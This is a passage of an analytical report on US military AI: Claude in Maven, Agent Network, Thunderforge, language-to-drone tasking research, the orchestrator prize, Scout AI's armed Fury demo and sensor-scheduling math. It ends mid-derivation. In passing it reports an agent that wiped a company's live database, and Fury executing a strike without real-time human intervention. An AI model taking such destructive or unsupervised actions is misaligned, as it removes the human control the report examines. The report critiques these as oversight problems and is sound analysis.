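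The language model in Maven has been Claude, made by Anthropic, which partnered with Palantir in November 2024 to bring Claude to classified networks. In 2026 Anthropic rejected contract language permitting "any lawful use" of Claude and sought to keep limits on its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth held that the company must allow any use the Pentagon deemed lawful. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Anthropic challenged the government's actions in court.

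In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven other companies for AI on its classified networks, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026). CSIS found it unclear which of the new suppliers' models, if any, would become available in Maven. Test results for an agent running on one model may not hold when it switches to another.

### What the Iran war figures measure

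The most widely quoted figures about Maven come from the war with Iran, which began in February 2026 and which the US military calls Operation Epic Fury. According to CSIS, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the system existed. In May, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled US forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" within weeks (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). He later put the period at 38 days (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). That averages about 340 targets a day, roughly a third of the first day's total.

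Stanley runs the office responsible for Maven, and no independent body has published a check of his figure. The figure may well be accurate, since armed forces keep records of what they strike, but the share to credit to the software is much less certain. "Enabled" and "helped" could cover both a launcher that a vision model found an hour before the strike and a command bunker that analysts had kept on file for years and merely viewed in Maven. The opening day of a planned campaign probably included many targets like the bunker, because staff had time to develop them beforehand. Stanley also doesn't define a target, so an airbase could count as one target or as dozens of separate aim points.

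Stanley also told Congress that the systems had compressed "targeting timelines from days into seconds", and in the same statement that the time needed to synchronise targeting across Central Command's region had fallen from weeks to hours. The first claim can't refer to the full targeting cycle, which includes legal review, a commander's decision and usually a flight. It more likely refers to one step, such as finding the records on a target or ranking the aircraft that could reach it. The second claim is more informative because it covers coordination among many people, though Stanley gives no data to support it.

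None of these figures measures accuracy. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing analytical rigour or the quality of judgement, but outsiders would need to know how often staff misidentified targets with and without the system to test that claim. The Pentagon hasn't published such a comparison. The count of 13,000 also doesn't show whether each target was what staff believed it to be, the question that made the strike on a school in Minab so important.

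It is even harder to establish how much the language model contributed. News reports cited by CSIS describe the use of Claude through Maven during the war, but not what it did for any particular target. It may have summarised reports for thousands of strikes or drafted options for a few. The only public estimate of the models' effect on speed is still the fivefold gain reported by the anonymous official, who didn't break it down by task.

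Tom's Hardware also reports a claim by Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. At that rate, Maven could produce as many recommendations in an hour as the number of targets US forces struck on the busy first day. The pace of a campaign therefore probably depends more on aircraft and munitions, or on the time people spend deciding which recommendations deserve a strike, than on how fast Maven generates them.

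### Twenty people and two thousand

A frequently repeated claim about staffing comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of prewar exercises in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in 2023 and 2024. An assessment that CSIS quotes found that about 20 people in the corps's targeting cell could match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff.

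The comparison behind the hundredfold saving in people may not count the same people on both sides. According to the quoted assessment, the corps's cell had 20 people in it, while the Iraq cell "benefitted from" its 2,000, who could include analysts and planners elsewhere. If so, a fair count for the exercise would also include the people who supply Maven's data, check its vision models and keep it running. An exercise is also easier than a war in some ways, since its organisers decide how many targets appear and how confusing they are. The result supports the more modest conclusion that a small team with shared data can do work that used to require many people moving information between separate systems.

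The improvement shown by the 20-person cell is weak evidence about language models. The exercises took place in 2023 and 2024, and Palantir and Anthropic announced their partnership only in November 2024. CSIS describes Anthropic as the first developer of leading models to deploy them on classified networks. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from computer vision, data integration and the shared interface. Writers who cite the cell as evidence for agents are crediting agents with work that older software did.

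### How many people use Maven?

Official and press counts of Maven's users don't fit together neatly:

- CSIS gives more than 20,000 in May 2025. It combines this with Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months to estimate roughly 80,000 a year later.
- Tom's Hardware still gives more than 20,000 in its account of the March 2026 memo, which suggests an old figure.
- Stanley gave Congress a figure of over 50,000 in May 2026, and also described a fourfold increase in users during the war.
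- James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said in September that there were about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 by then, as Harper reports.

If Maven had 50,000 users in January and the total then quadrupled, Stanley should have reported about 200,000. He may have meant a fourfold increase in one region or in daily activity. All the sources report that use grew fast, and the September figure is the best available total.

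Even a correct total wouldn't show how many people use Maven for targeting, because some of the 100,000 users may use it only for other work. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* lists logistics, force readiness and budget data among its newer uses, and Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, reports that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data.

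### Thunderforge

Thunderforge is for a slower part of military planning. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, awarded Scale AI a prototype contract for Thunderforge. DefenseScoop (2025) reports that the system combines Scale's agents, Anduril's Lattice platform and Microsoft's language-model technology, and that Indo-Pacific Command and European Command would receive it first. According to Defense One (2025), the commands were to use it to develop campaigns, allocate resources across a theatre and make strategic assessments. The Defense Innovation Unit didn't disclose the contract's value.

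According to MeriTalk, the contract announcement describes agents that simulate wargames and refine proposed courses of action. Planners would start with a draft plan, such as moving a squadron to one island and fuel to another. Agents would set up and run a simulation of it, look for the points where it fails and suggest changes. The value of those changes depends heavily on the simulation, because a plan refined against a poor model of the enemy may not work against the real one.

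Scale AI makes larger claims in *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), a post on its website. The post describes agents that "will be designed" to run thousands of simulations overnight. It also describes a separate system in which software immediately directs a better sensor to look when a cheap one detects something odd. That would be tasking, but the description comes from the vendor, the architecture is still in development, and the public accounts of the Thunderforge contract don't include it. The Pentagon has pursued plain-language tasking elsewhere, including through a prize for software that directs groups of drones.

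The only performance figure for Thunderforge also comes from its vendor. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page for an electronic book, advertises a 36% cut in strategic and operational planning time. *Media Monitor* (2026), which credits Breaking Defense and describes the same book, reports more narrowly that planning teams completed *mission analysis* 36% faster in tests by "a leading defense research organization", with work at least as good as that of control groups. Mission analysis is an early part of planning, in which staff work out what an order requires and what obstacles they face, so this result doesn't show that the whole plan takes 36% less time.

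This test used control groups, which makes it better designed than DASH-3, where the Air Force compared the best tool with people in general. But neither account names the testing organisation or gives the number of teams, the task or the grading method, so the 36% remains a vendor's claim. The figure is interesting mainly because it is much smaller than the gains from DASH. Software can write an option in seconds, but a planning team also has to read it, argue about it and fit it to the rest of the plan, so a gain of about a third is closer to what one would expect from a test that measures the team's work as well as the software's.

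### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth combined these separate efforts into a department-wide one in a memo of 9 January 2026. In its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the Department of War (2026), the administration's new name for the Defense Department, set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects". Each has one accountable leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration by users due within six months. Agent Network, the project closest to targeting, is meant to develop agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents cover general and office use, while others deal with drone swarms, simulation and intelligence.

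The strategy set conditions for later programmes but did not itself field any systems. Hegseth told officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that a system doesn't do quite what its users intend. He listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. He also ordered that contracts for AI services include standard "any lawful use" language within 180 days.

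Hegseth wants new models available to the forces within 30 days of their public release because commercial models improve within months, while military procurement can take years. A cautious department may therefore end up giving its staff obsolete tools. The 30-day deadline makes good sense for an office program that drafts letters, but it is harder to justify for an agent that helps build target packages. If evaluators need three months to measure how often the agent confuses two kinds of vehicle, its underlying model could change before they finish.

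The memo's measures of success also emphasise pace. Officials must track how quickly they deploy a system, how long an operational cycle takes, how much people use the software and its "mission impact". Officials could define mission impact to include accuracy, but the unclassified text doesn't require them to report false identifications or cases in which a user corrected an agent.

### Agent Network

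The Pentagon launched Agent Network on 25 June 2026, two weeks before the six-month deadline. The chief digital and AI office leads it with the commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The contractors include Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra. Officials say in the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* that the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds".

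This goes further than the assistants in Maven in one respect: an agent that scans continuously under a standing instruction selects which developments to bring to people's attention, whereas an analyst querying a database chooses what to ask. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* adds that the network will recommend courses of action, which is drafting. Neither account describes agents that task sensors or send a target package from one approver to the next, although Hegseth's phrase "kill chain execution" could cover both.

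The first planned uses are military decision-making and "predictive targeting", a term the officials don't define. It might mean forecasting where a mobile launcher will be in an hour so that a drone can keep it in view, or predicting which buildings or people will become worth attacking.

Officials also say that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". On a plain reading, a person makes the final choice and the software fires nothing, but the word "select" could still allow the software to narrow the candidates first. If 200 vehicles moved overnight and the agents showed a commander only three, who then chose from those, an official could truthfully say that no machine selected a target, even though the commander never saw the other 197.

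It's also unclear what "launch" meant. Officials promised rigorous testing "throughout development and fielding", which suggests neither was finished in June. They didn't name the units that would use the software first or give an error rate it had to meet.

Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* reports some outside doubts, including one from Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP. He argues that a language model performs only a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it generates, and so must fail at problems that need more. The argument has some force for a model working alone, but less for an agent, which can pass a hard calculation to other software, such as the pairing programs that armies have used for decades. The agent itself must still choose the right program, give it the right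 inputs and read the result correctly.

Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about agents, has seen them compress weeks of analysts' work into an afternoon, but he also points to one that wiped a company's live database. He thinks the danger is a confident agent with no log of its actions and no person responsible for the decision. Agent Network's promise that commanders stay in charge addresses the concern about responsibility, but the public announcement doesn't describe what the agents record about the options they discard.

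### European Command's agents

European Command takes part in both Thunderforge and Agent Network. Stanley told Congress in May 2026 that his office and the command had also built a Decision Advantage Environment, which turns Maven into a single command-and-control system and replaces the older shared map of the battlefield. He said the two were developing an "Agentic Warfighting" initiative as the next step, for "enhanced decision-making and process automation".

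His statement gives almost no detail beyond that phrase. "Process automation" might mean routing a target package between offices, or it might mean filling in daily reports. The initiative may also share software or staff with Agent Network, since the same office and command work on both. The evidence doesn't establish that it is a separate fielded system.

### The agents on GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general platform for commercial language models, hosts by far the most military agents. In March 2026 Google added Agent Designer, a tool that builds agents from staff members' plain-language descriptions. According to ExecutiveGov's *Google Adds Agent Designer to Gemini for Government*, the tool was for unclassified work, such as listing the action items from a meeting or drafting an award submission.

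Stanley reported 1.2 million GenAI.mil users and over 60,000 agents in May. By July there were almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*) and more than 100,000 custom agents (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page sponsored by Google, puts the number of agents since the tool's introduction at more than half a million. That figure is a vendor's claim and may include agents that people made once and abandoned. ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the platform at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

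Very little of this is targeting. Many of these agents may be just saved instructions and some reference documents, which would make them chat assistants in this report's terms. But the war brought similar tools closer to operations. *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) describes specialists who worked beside the staff of Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies, and built apps with them during the fighting.

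One of Stanley's examples also applies to the targeting staff's work. He told Congress that agents on GenAI.mil provide "real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict". A trainee can use such an agent as a better manual when preparing for an exam, but a staff officer planning a strike could ask it the same question, and the answer could influence the plan before a military lawyer saw it. Stanley gives no figures for how often the guidance is right.

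The Pentagon plans to move GenAI.mil to higher levels of classification, where operational data is available. A defence official who works on intelligence security but is not directly involved in Agent Network told Defense One that tracking every agent's performance is already a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. A faulty home-made agent might spoil an award submission on an unclassified network, but the same kind of agent on a classified network could summarise the reports that go into a target folder. The folder's reviewers might have no record of who built the agent or whether anyone tested it.

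## How does a plain-language order become a task for a drone or sensor?

The agents on GenAI.mil mostly produce text for someone to read. To task a drone, software has to turn a sentence into commands the vehicle can carry out, and the sentence rarely contains enough information. "Watch the bridge until the convoy has passed" is clear to two soldiers who have looked at the same map, but a drone's autopilot needs coordinates, an altitude, a camera angle and a test for when to stop, which a person or a program has to supply.

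### From a sentence to a flight

Robotics researchers divide the work in different ways, but a system has to complete roughly six stages, either one at a time or within a single model.

1. **Parsing.** The language model picks out the action (watch), the object (the bridge) and the condition that ends the task (the convoy has passed). If someone speaks the order, other software first turns the sound into text. "Watch" could mean recording video for later or raising an alarm when anything moves, and the grammar doesn't settle which.
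2. **Grounding.** The system links each phrase to a particular thing on a map or in a camera image. This can be hard even for a word like "convoy". Davidovic imagines a drone feed that shows four vehicles, a patrol report of "a small convoy" and an intercepted fuel request for a different number of trucks. The system has to infer whether these are the same convoy.
3. **Splitting the goal.** The model breaks the order into smaller tasks, such as flying to a vantage point, pointing the camera and counting vehicles. With several vehicles it also has to assign roles. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* describes research in which one operator guides a supervisory agent, which then hands out tasks to a team of underwater vehicles. The order doesn't say whether the job needs one drone or two.
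4. **Checking constraints.** Software compares the plan with the battery, the terrain and any closed airspace. Someone has to have entered those limits, and some of them change. *Contextualized Autonomous Drone Navigation using LLMs Deployed in Edge-Cloud Computing*, a 2025 paper of that title, tests whether language models can correctly alter a drone's map for events such as a lunch break or a flock of birds. How much of the map a flock closes off is a matter of interpretation.
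5. **Calling the control functions.** The system sends commands such as "fly to this point" to the vehicle's existing autopilot, which controls the motors. An altitude of 100 might mean feet or metres, above sea level or above the take-off point. The autopilot will accept a valid number even if it means the wrong height.
6. **Reporting back.** The system tracks how far the task has got, stops when it is complete and tells the operator. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Fly as Instructed*, list this tracking among the things that current models for language-guided flight still find difficult, along with following the instruction accurately and avoiding obstacles. An order with "until" in it depends on tracking more than most.

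The bridge order involves no weapon, and it still leaves at least six points open:

| Left open | Who is best placed to settle it | What may settle it if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Which bridge | The person giving the order, by pointing at a map | The model, which may pick the nearest bridge or the last one mentioned |
| Which convoy | The person giving the order, or an analyst with the latest reports | The first group of vehicles that the vision software detects |
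| When it has "passed" | The person giving the order | A rule in the program, such as two minutes with no vehicle on the bridge |
| How close to fly | The unit's commander, through limits set in advance | A default distance from the engineers, or the model's guess |
| What to do if the drone loses its view | The commander, before take-off, because the radio link may fail too | The autopilot's standard response, such as hovering or flying home |
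| What to do if no convoy comes | The person giving the order, with a time limit | The battery |

A unit can learn a default set by an engineer because it is the same every time, but a language model's choice may change with the wording of the order, or between two runs with the same wording. The software can ask the soldier to clarify an ambiguous order only if it detects the ambiguity. If its map shows only one bridge, an order that mentions "the bridge" will appear unambiguous, even if the soldier meant a pontoon bridge that army engineers put up yesterday.

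### Writing code against a fixed library

One way to organise these stages is to give the language model a list of functions, such as "fly to", "point camera" and "count vehicles", and have it write a short program that uses them. The model can call only the functions on the list. If the list has no function for releasing a weapon, the program cannot release one, even if the model misreads the order. A person or another program can also read the code before the drone takes off.

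*AeroGen* (Astu and Simmhan, 2026) tested this design in simulated and real settings, on 20 navigation tasks and five missions that also required the drone to analyse what it saw. The model was given the exact form of each function, the flight limits and current information about the drone and its surroundings. With this guidance, success on the five analytical missions rose from 8% to 100%. Writing the code took less than 200 seconds and cost less than 50 cents per mission.

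A later test makes the 100% look fragile. *AeroEval* (2026) reports that AeroGen, with one attempt at each program, succeeded in only 34% of runs on its main analytical missions. The tests may have differed in missions, models or scoring. A generator that succeeds once on a mission may also fail often when asked again, which would show up in a score based on repeated runs.

AeroEval adds two rounds of checks and sends a failed program back to the model to rewrite. Software first checks the code's structure, its use of the functions and whether it matches the order. It then checks the path the drone flew in a simulator. Success rose from 55% to 95% on 20 navigation tasks and from 34% to 88% of runs on the analytical missions. In a separate comparison, the success rate was 44% with only the code checks and 56% with only the flight-path checks, against 88% for the full system, because the two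 rounds caught different errors. These included flying at the wrong altitude, missing part of an area and mishandling the kind of switch that ends the bridge order, where an event triggers the next task.

All of AeroEval's tests were simulated. A simulated flight can show that a program lacks a command for the drone to return, but it can't show what would happen if a convoy stopped for an hour on a bridge unless someone thought to simulate that.

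Smaller open models have done much worse at issuing commands. *Taking Flight with Dialogue* (2025) connected several of them to PX4, an open-source autopilot, and paired each with a vision model that detected objects. The best pairing completed 40% of its missions in simulation. A DeepSeek model produced valid commands only 38% of the time and achieved no meaningful success. Missions also failed because the vision models missed objects or detected ones that weren't there.

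### Translating into a language that software can check

A second approach is for the model to translate the order into a formal language, in which every statement has one exact meaning. Conventional planning software then searches for a route that satisfies the statement. Researchers often use linear temporal logic, a notation for what must hold over time. Let $W$ mean "the camera has the bridge in view" and $P$ mean "the convoy has passed". A first attempt at the order is

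$$W \;\mathcal{U}\; P$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ stands for "until". The formula is true if $P$ becomes true at some moment and $W$ holds at every moment before it. Writing the order this way exposes several questions that the English hides:

- If the formula applies from take-off, the drone has to have the bridge in view before it gets there. The translation needs an extra step that says "first reach a viewing position".
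- If a cloud hides the bridge for one second, the drone has violated the order. A soldier would tolerate the gap, so someone has to decide how long a gap is acceptable.
- If the convoy never comes, $P$ never becomes true and the mission fails. A variant called "weak until" would let the drone keep watching indefinitely, and nothing in the sentence says which version the speaker meant.

A formula is useful because software can prove whether a plan satisfies it, given a model of the map and the drone. But the proof doesn't check whether the formula matches the original order. If the language model has linked "the bridge" to the wrong bridge, the planner will produce a plan that provably satisfies the formula but sends the drone to watch the wrong bridge.

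The best-known tests of this method used robots other than drones. In 2023, Liu and colleagues described Lang2LTL, which translated navigation commands for 21 city-sized maps, and showed a physical robot following 52 varied commands indoors. The indoor demonstration is good evidence that the translation can work outside a simulator, but it doesn't give a success rate to compare with the drone tests.

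### Steering directly from camera images

A vision-language-action model combines most of the stages in one network. *VLA-AN* (2025) gives a typical definition, in which the model takes in the instruction, a colour image and a depth image at each moment and outputs the next action. *UAV-Flow++* (2026) describes a common training method, in which the model first learns to imitate recorded flights, both real and simulated, and then improves by trial and error in a simulator.

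Such models now perform short manoeuvres well. *WorldVLN* (2026) reports tests of a related model on UAV-Flow, a benchmark of brief flights with instructions that combine up to three types of movement. The model succeeded in 79.12% of cases when the instructions followed fixed templates and 78.02% when the wording was free. Since about a fifth of attempts failed even with fixed templates, understanding different phrasings no longer seems to be the main obstacle, at least for orders like "approach the car", where success was above 95% either way.

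Longer outdoor flights are much harder. *OpenFlyV2* (2026) reports 100 real flights by a commercial DJI drone with the model running on board. Half the instructions named one landmark and half named two. The drone had to visit the landmarks in order and stop near the last one within a time limit, and nobody intervened after an operator entered the instruction. It succeeded 48 times, but with so few flights the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 58%. This is a respectable research result, because two of the four sites were new to the model and it had no training on real flight paths. But if such a drone reported that no convoy had crossed, the report would be weak evidence, because the drone might have been watching the wrong place.

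AeroEval's drones flew in simulators, while OpenFlyV2's flew over real parks and campuses, so the difference between 95% and 48% doesn't show that writing code works twice as well as direct steering. Regardless of the scores, a person can inspect code and formulas before take-off. A model that steers directly produces its actions as it flies, so there may be nothing to review beforehand except the original sentence.

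### The Pentagon's orchestrator prize

The US military is trying to buy this kind of translation for whole groups of vehicles. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) joined the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops uses for drones, to open a contest worth up to $100 million. DIU (2026) asked for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator" that turns a commander's spoken, written or touch input into instructions for machines. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who then led the warfare group, wanted people to state desired effects, limits, timing and priorities in ordinary language, which is closer to setting a goal than to giving a specific order.

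Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) quotes sample orders from the guidance for companies. One specifies five craft in a particular formation, which leaves little to interpret. Another tells vehicles to hold position, save battery and wait "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The line is on a map, but someone or something has to judge what counts as a threat. The order also doesn't specify what the vehicles should do once a threat has crossed.

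According to Bloomberg News' *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' voices into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have targeting authority. Manson, in *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech*, reports that several people close to the effort, including defence officials, also wanted to restrict generative AI to translation. This limit is useful because it keeps a language model away from the flight controls and the weapons. But translation includes grounding, so a model can still greatly influence the outcome by deciding which vehicles the word "threat" refers to.

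The contest's later phases move towards weapons. Manson reports that they include "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination". She also reports that SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI were competing. Anthropic submitted a proposal, according to Bloomberg News' *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). Google's submission succeeded, but the company withdrew in February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg News' *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

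Manson described the competition as lasting six months, but it was apparently still unfinished after ten. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* says that evaluators tested the entries live and considered whether each reduced the operator's workload. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the department promised in November to publish results when the contest ends. Until then, there is no public figure for how often any entry carried out an order as the speaker meant it. Workload can't replace that figure, because it also falls when the software stops prompting the operator with questions.

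### Scout AI's Fury demonstration

The most detailed public demonstration of an armed orchestrator comes from the startup Scout AI (2026), which released a video on 18 February 2026 of its Fury software directing a ground vehicle and several drones in central California. A commander stated an objective, and Fury drew up a plan and submitted it for approval. It then gave each vehicle its task and adjusted the plan along the way. At the end of the footage, according to NextGen Defense, one drone attacked the target while another kept watch and generated a report.

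Fury combines these designs. TechSpot, drawing partly on WIRED's interview with Scout AI's chief executive, Colby Adcock, reports that a model with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) planned the mission. It delegated parts to models of about 10 billion parameters on the vehicles, and these issued commands to the driving and flight software. Scout AI says Fury reads each vehicle's technical documentation and writes instructions in the format the vehicle already accepts. Flaherty's *Swarm control* describes the underlying system as a vision-language-action model. Reading the documentation could save months of engineering when a unit receives a new drone, but it also means the model interprets the manual as well as the order.

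Scout AI says the software "keeps the human at the center" and that an operator stayed in the loop to supervise. In its release, the company also says there was no "manual operating". TechSpot reports that the system "executed the kill sequence without real-time human intervention". Defence Blog's *Scout AI raises $100M to build AI brain for unmanned warfare* later called the run a "fully autonomous, end-to-end strike mission".

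These accounts are compatible if a person approved the plan at the start and then watched. Scout AI says the commander approved the plan before the drones found the truck. When one drone identified it, Fury redirected the others and arranged the follow-on actions. The commander had therefore approved a search and a conditional attack, and the software supplied the identification that met the condition. The company doesn't say whether the supervisor had to confirm that identification, or how much time there was to stop the drone, so it's unclear whether a person had a decision to make between the truck being found and being destroyed.

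A Pentagon experiment in January appears to have divided the work differently. In a video of four drones attacking three simulated tanks, the narrator said the lead drone would identify what to hit. But Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. Both demonstrations fit the phrase "human in the loop", but a person chose the particular objects only in Auterion's account.

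Scout AI's video is good evidence that the parts can work together on real hardware. It shows little about reliability, because the company chose the site and the target, an unarmed truck, and hasn't published how many attempts it made. Scout AI estimated that the system needed at least another year of development before deployment. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told reporters that the United States needs to adopt such technology to stay competitive, but he also said it is hard to verify that these models behave reliably.

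### Reading the order back

Soldiers and pilots already guard against misunderstanding by repeating an instruction and waiting for confirmation. An orchestrator can do the same, but repeating "watching the bridge until the convoy has passed" would only show that speech recognition had not mistaken "bridge" for "ridge", not that the software had chosen the right bridge. A useful read-back states the details the software has filled in: the bridge, marked on a map; a convoy of four to six vehicles from the north; a distance of 800 metres; and a return after two hours if nothing comes.

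The read-back also has to describe the commands the drone will actually receive. The 2025 paper on contextualised navigation scores a model's plain-language description of a flight path separately from its conversion of that path into drone commands, and a model can get one right and the other wrong. An operator might then approve a correct description when the commands are faulty. It would be safer for ordinary software to draw the map and fill in the numbers directly from the commands, without a language model. AeroEval's results suggest showing a simulated flight as well, since checking the code alone missed many errors.

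An operator can check each of those details when confirming one drone's task, but will probably start approving tasks without checking them when confirming twenty in a minute. The purpose of the orchestrator is to let one operator direct many vehicles, so this problem is built into its use. A sensible compromise is to ask the operator only about points where a wrong guess would have serious consequences, such as the identity of the bridge, and to leave the camera angle to the software. Someone has to list those points in advance, because a model that misidentifies the bridge may also misjudge whether its identity needs checking.

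Confirmation before take-off also can't cover changes made during the flight. Fury adjusts its plan as events unfold, and the prize contest requires software that works when the radio link is intermittent. Under the contest's guidance, companies should therefore show operators realistically what the vehicles can hear and are doing, to prevent "false assumptions of control". If the drone at the bridge loses its link and then sees a second convoy, the operator can't tell it which one the order meant. The operator has to decide beforehand whether the drone should stay, follow or come home in that situation.

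## Who decides where sensors look when agents do the tasking?

A drone watching a bridge can't also watch the village behind it, so someone has to choose between them before anyone writes the order. This choice is part of collection management, the staff work of turning a commander's questions into sensor tasks and prioritizing them. An agent that takes over some of this work also affects what evidence will exist when someone has to approve a strike.

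### From a commander's question to a sensor task

*Priority Intelligence Requirement Management in Divisions and Corps* (Cline, Evans and Harrington, 2025) describes how large US Army headquarters should divide the work. A commander might want to know, for example, whether the enemy will move missile launchers into a river valley this week.

1. **Priority question.** Intelligence staff draft the question, and the commander approves it and ranks it against others.
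2. **Indicators.** Analysts who combine all kinds of reporting list observable signs of an answer, such as fuel trucks arriving or engineers strengthening a bridge.
3. **Specific information requirements.** Specialists in imagery, intercepted radio and other sources turn each sign into something to look for at a set place and time. One might be whether heavy trucks use the northern track between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.
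4. **Tasks.** The collection manager assigns the headquarters' own sensors and asks higher commands for others, such as a satellite pass.

The U.S. Marine Corps' *MAGTF Intelligence Collection* follows the same order. There are usually more requirements than sensors, so the result is a ranked schedule. A drone might watch the northern track until midnight and then a crossing elsewhere, while no sensor is assigned to a farmhouse near the track.

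What staff observe therefore depends on what someone asked. Cline and colleagues say a task aims to "confirm or deny" one of the commander's questions. If nobody asks who lives in the valley, nobody writes an indicator for it, and a sensor captures that information only by accident. Cline and colleagues also report that collection teams often have too few people to keep the questions up to date. An agent could help by proposing new indicators within minutes of a change in the enemy's behaviour.

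### How software ranks possible looks

Engineers have automated the last step for decades, usually without language models. A common method ranks each possible look by its expected information gain, meaning how much it should reduce uncertainty on average. Hero and Kreucher (2008), in *Information Theoretic Approaches to Sensor Management*, review several versions. The simplest is

$$G(a) = H(S) - \sum_{y} P(y \mid a)\, H(S \mid y, a)$$

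- $S$ is the unknown fact, such as whether a barn contains a launcher.
- $a$ is a possible look, meaning a sensor, a direction and a setting.
- $y$ is a result that the look might produce, and $P(y \mid a)$ is its probability.
- $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty calculated as $-\sum p \log_2 p$ over the possible answers. For a yes-or-no question it is 0 bits when the answer is certain and 1 bit when both answers are equally likely.

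The gain is the current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty expected after the look. The software calculates this for every available look, takes the one with the highest gain, updates its probabilities with the result and repeats the process. More elaborate versions plan several looks ahead. *Potential Game-Based Non-Myopic Sensor Network Planning for Multi-Target Tracking* (2018) does this for a network of sensors, and keeps the calculation manageable by counting only the uncertainty expected at the end of the plan.

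Hero and Kreucher simulated a radar following ten vehicles, whose movements came from an Army training exercise. When software chose where the radar looked, it tracked the vehicles with 35 looks about as well as an unmanaged sensor did with 750. But the software started with the correct number and positions of the vehicles, so the test shows that the method is good at following known vehicles and doesn't show whether it can find unknown ones.

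### How the objective changes what gets observed

Hero and Kreucher also simulated a sensor with one mode that was better at detecting movement and another that was better at recognising the type of target. When the software maximised information about position alone, it tracked the target almost as well as a rule designed for tracking. Changing only the objective, to information about position and velocity together, made the software track less well but classify the target much better.

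In the valley, suppose a drone has one free hour and analysts suspect that there is a launcher in the barn:

| Objective | Where the drone looks | What it leaves unobserved |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the launcher | The barn | The farmhouse and the next valley |
| Find out whom a strike might harm | The farmhouse | Whether the vehicle leaves the barn |
| Find out what else is in the area | The next valley | The barn and the farmhouse |

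*Information-Based Sensor Management for Simultaneous Multitarget Tracking and Identification*, by Kreucher, Hero and colleagues, compares information gain with two simpler rules that pointed the sensor at or near probable target locations. The paper notes that such rules have no natural way to value a search for new targets. Information gain can value a look at apparently empty ground, but only if the model allows for something to be there. In the paper's simulation, the number of vehicles was fixed and each belonged to one of three types. That was reasonable for a tracking experiment, but a scheduler with the same model would assign no information gain to checking for a family, because no value of $S$ includes one.

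Entropy also doesn't account for consequences. A bit of information about a truck's type counts as much as a bit about whether a house is occupied. Hero and Kreucher regard this as an advantage, because the sensor software can collect information and leave a later stage to weigh the risks. They call information gain a "near universal proxy" for other goals. In *A theoretical look at information-driven sensor management criteria*, Aoki, Bagchi and colleagues accept that many experiments support the approach but find its theoretical justification "inconclusive, conflicting, or debatable". Leaving the risks to a later stage is a particular weakness in targeting, because the commander who weighs them can't use evidence that nobody collected. Designers can give questions about civilians more weight, but someone has to decide how much.

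A language-model agent may generate its next task from the wording of the order and the results so far, without calculating any of this. Davidovic imagines an agent whose memory includes an earlier case in which tree shade changed a vehicle's apparent colour. The agent might then accept a lower confidence level or send a different sensor. She thinks software would probably make such choices better than people because it can process far more data, but she objects that it also decides how much evidence is enough. An agent could instead call a conventional scheduler as a tool. The formula would then choose where the sensor looks, but the language model might still decide what information to seek.

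### Two reports with the same words

The difference between a good look and a poor one can disappear in a summary. Suppose the probability that civilians are in the farmhouse is 0.2. A brief look would detect them 30% of the time if they were there, and a long watch 90% of the time. Neither ever reports civilians who aren't there. If $d$ is the detection rate, Bayes' rule gives the probability that civilians are present after a look that finds none:

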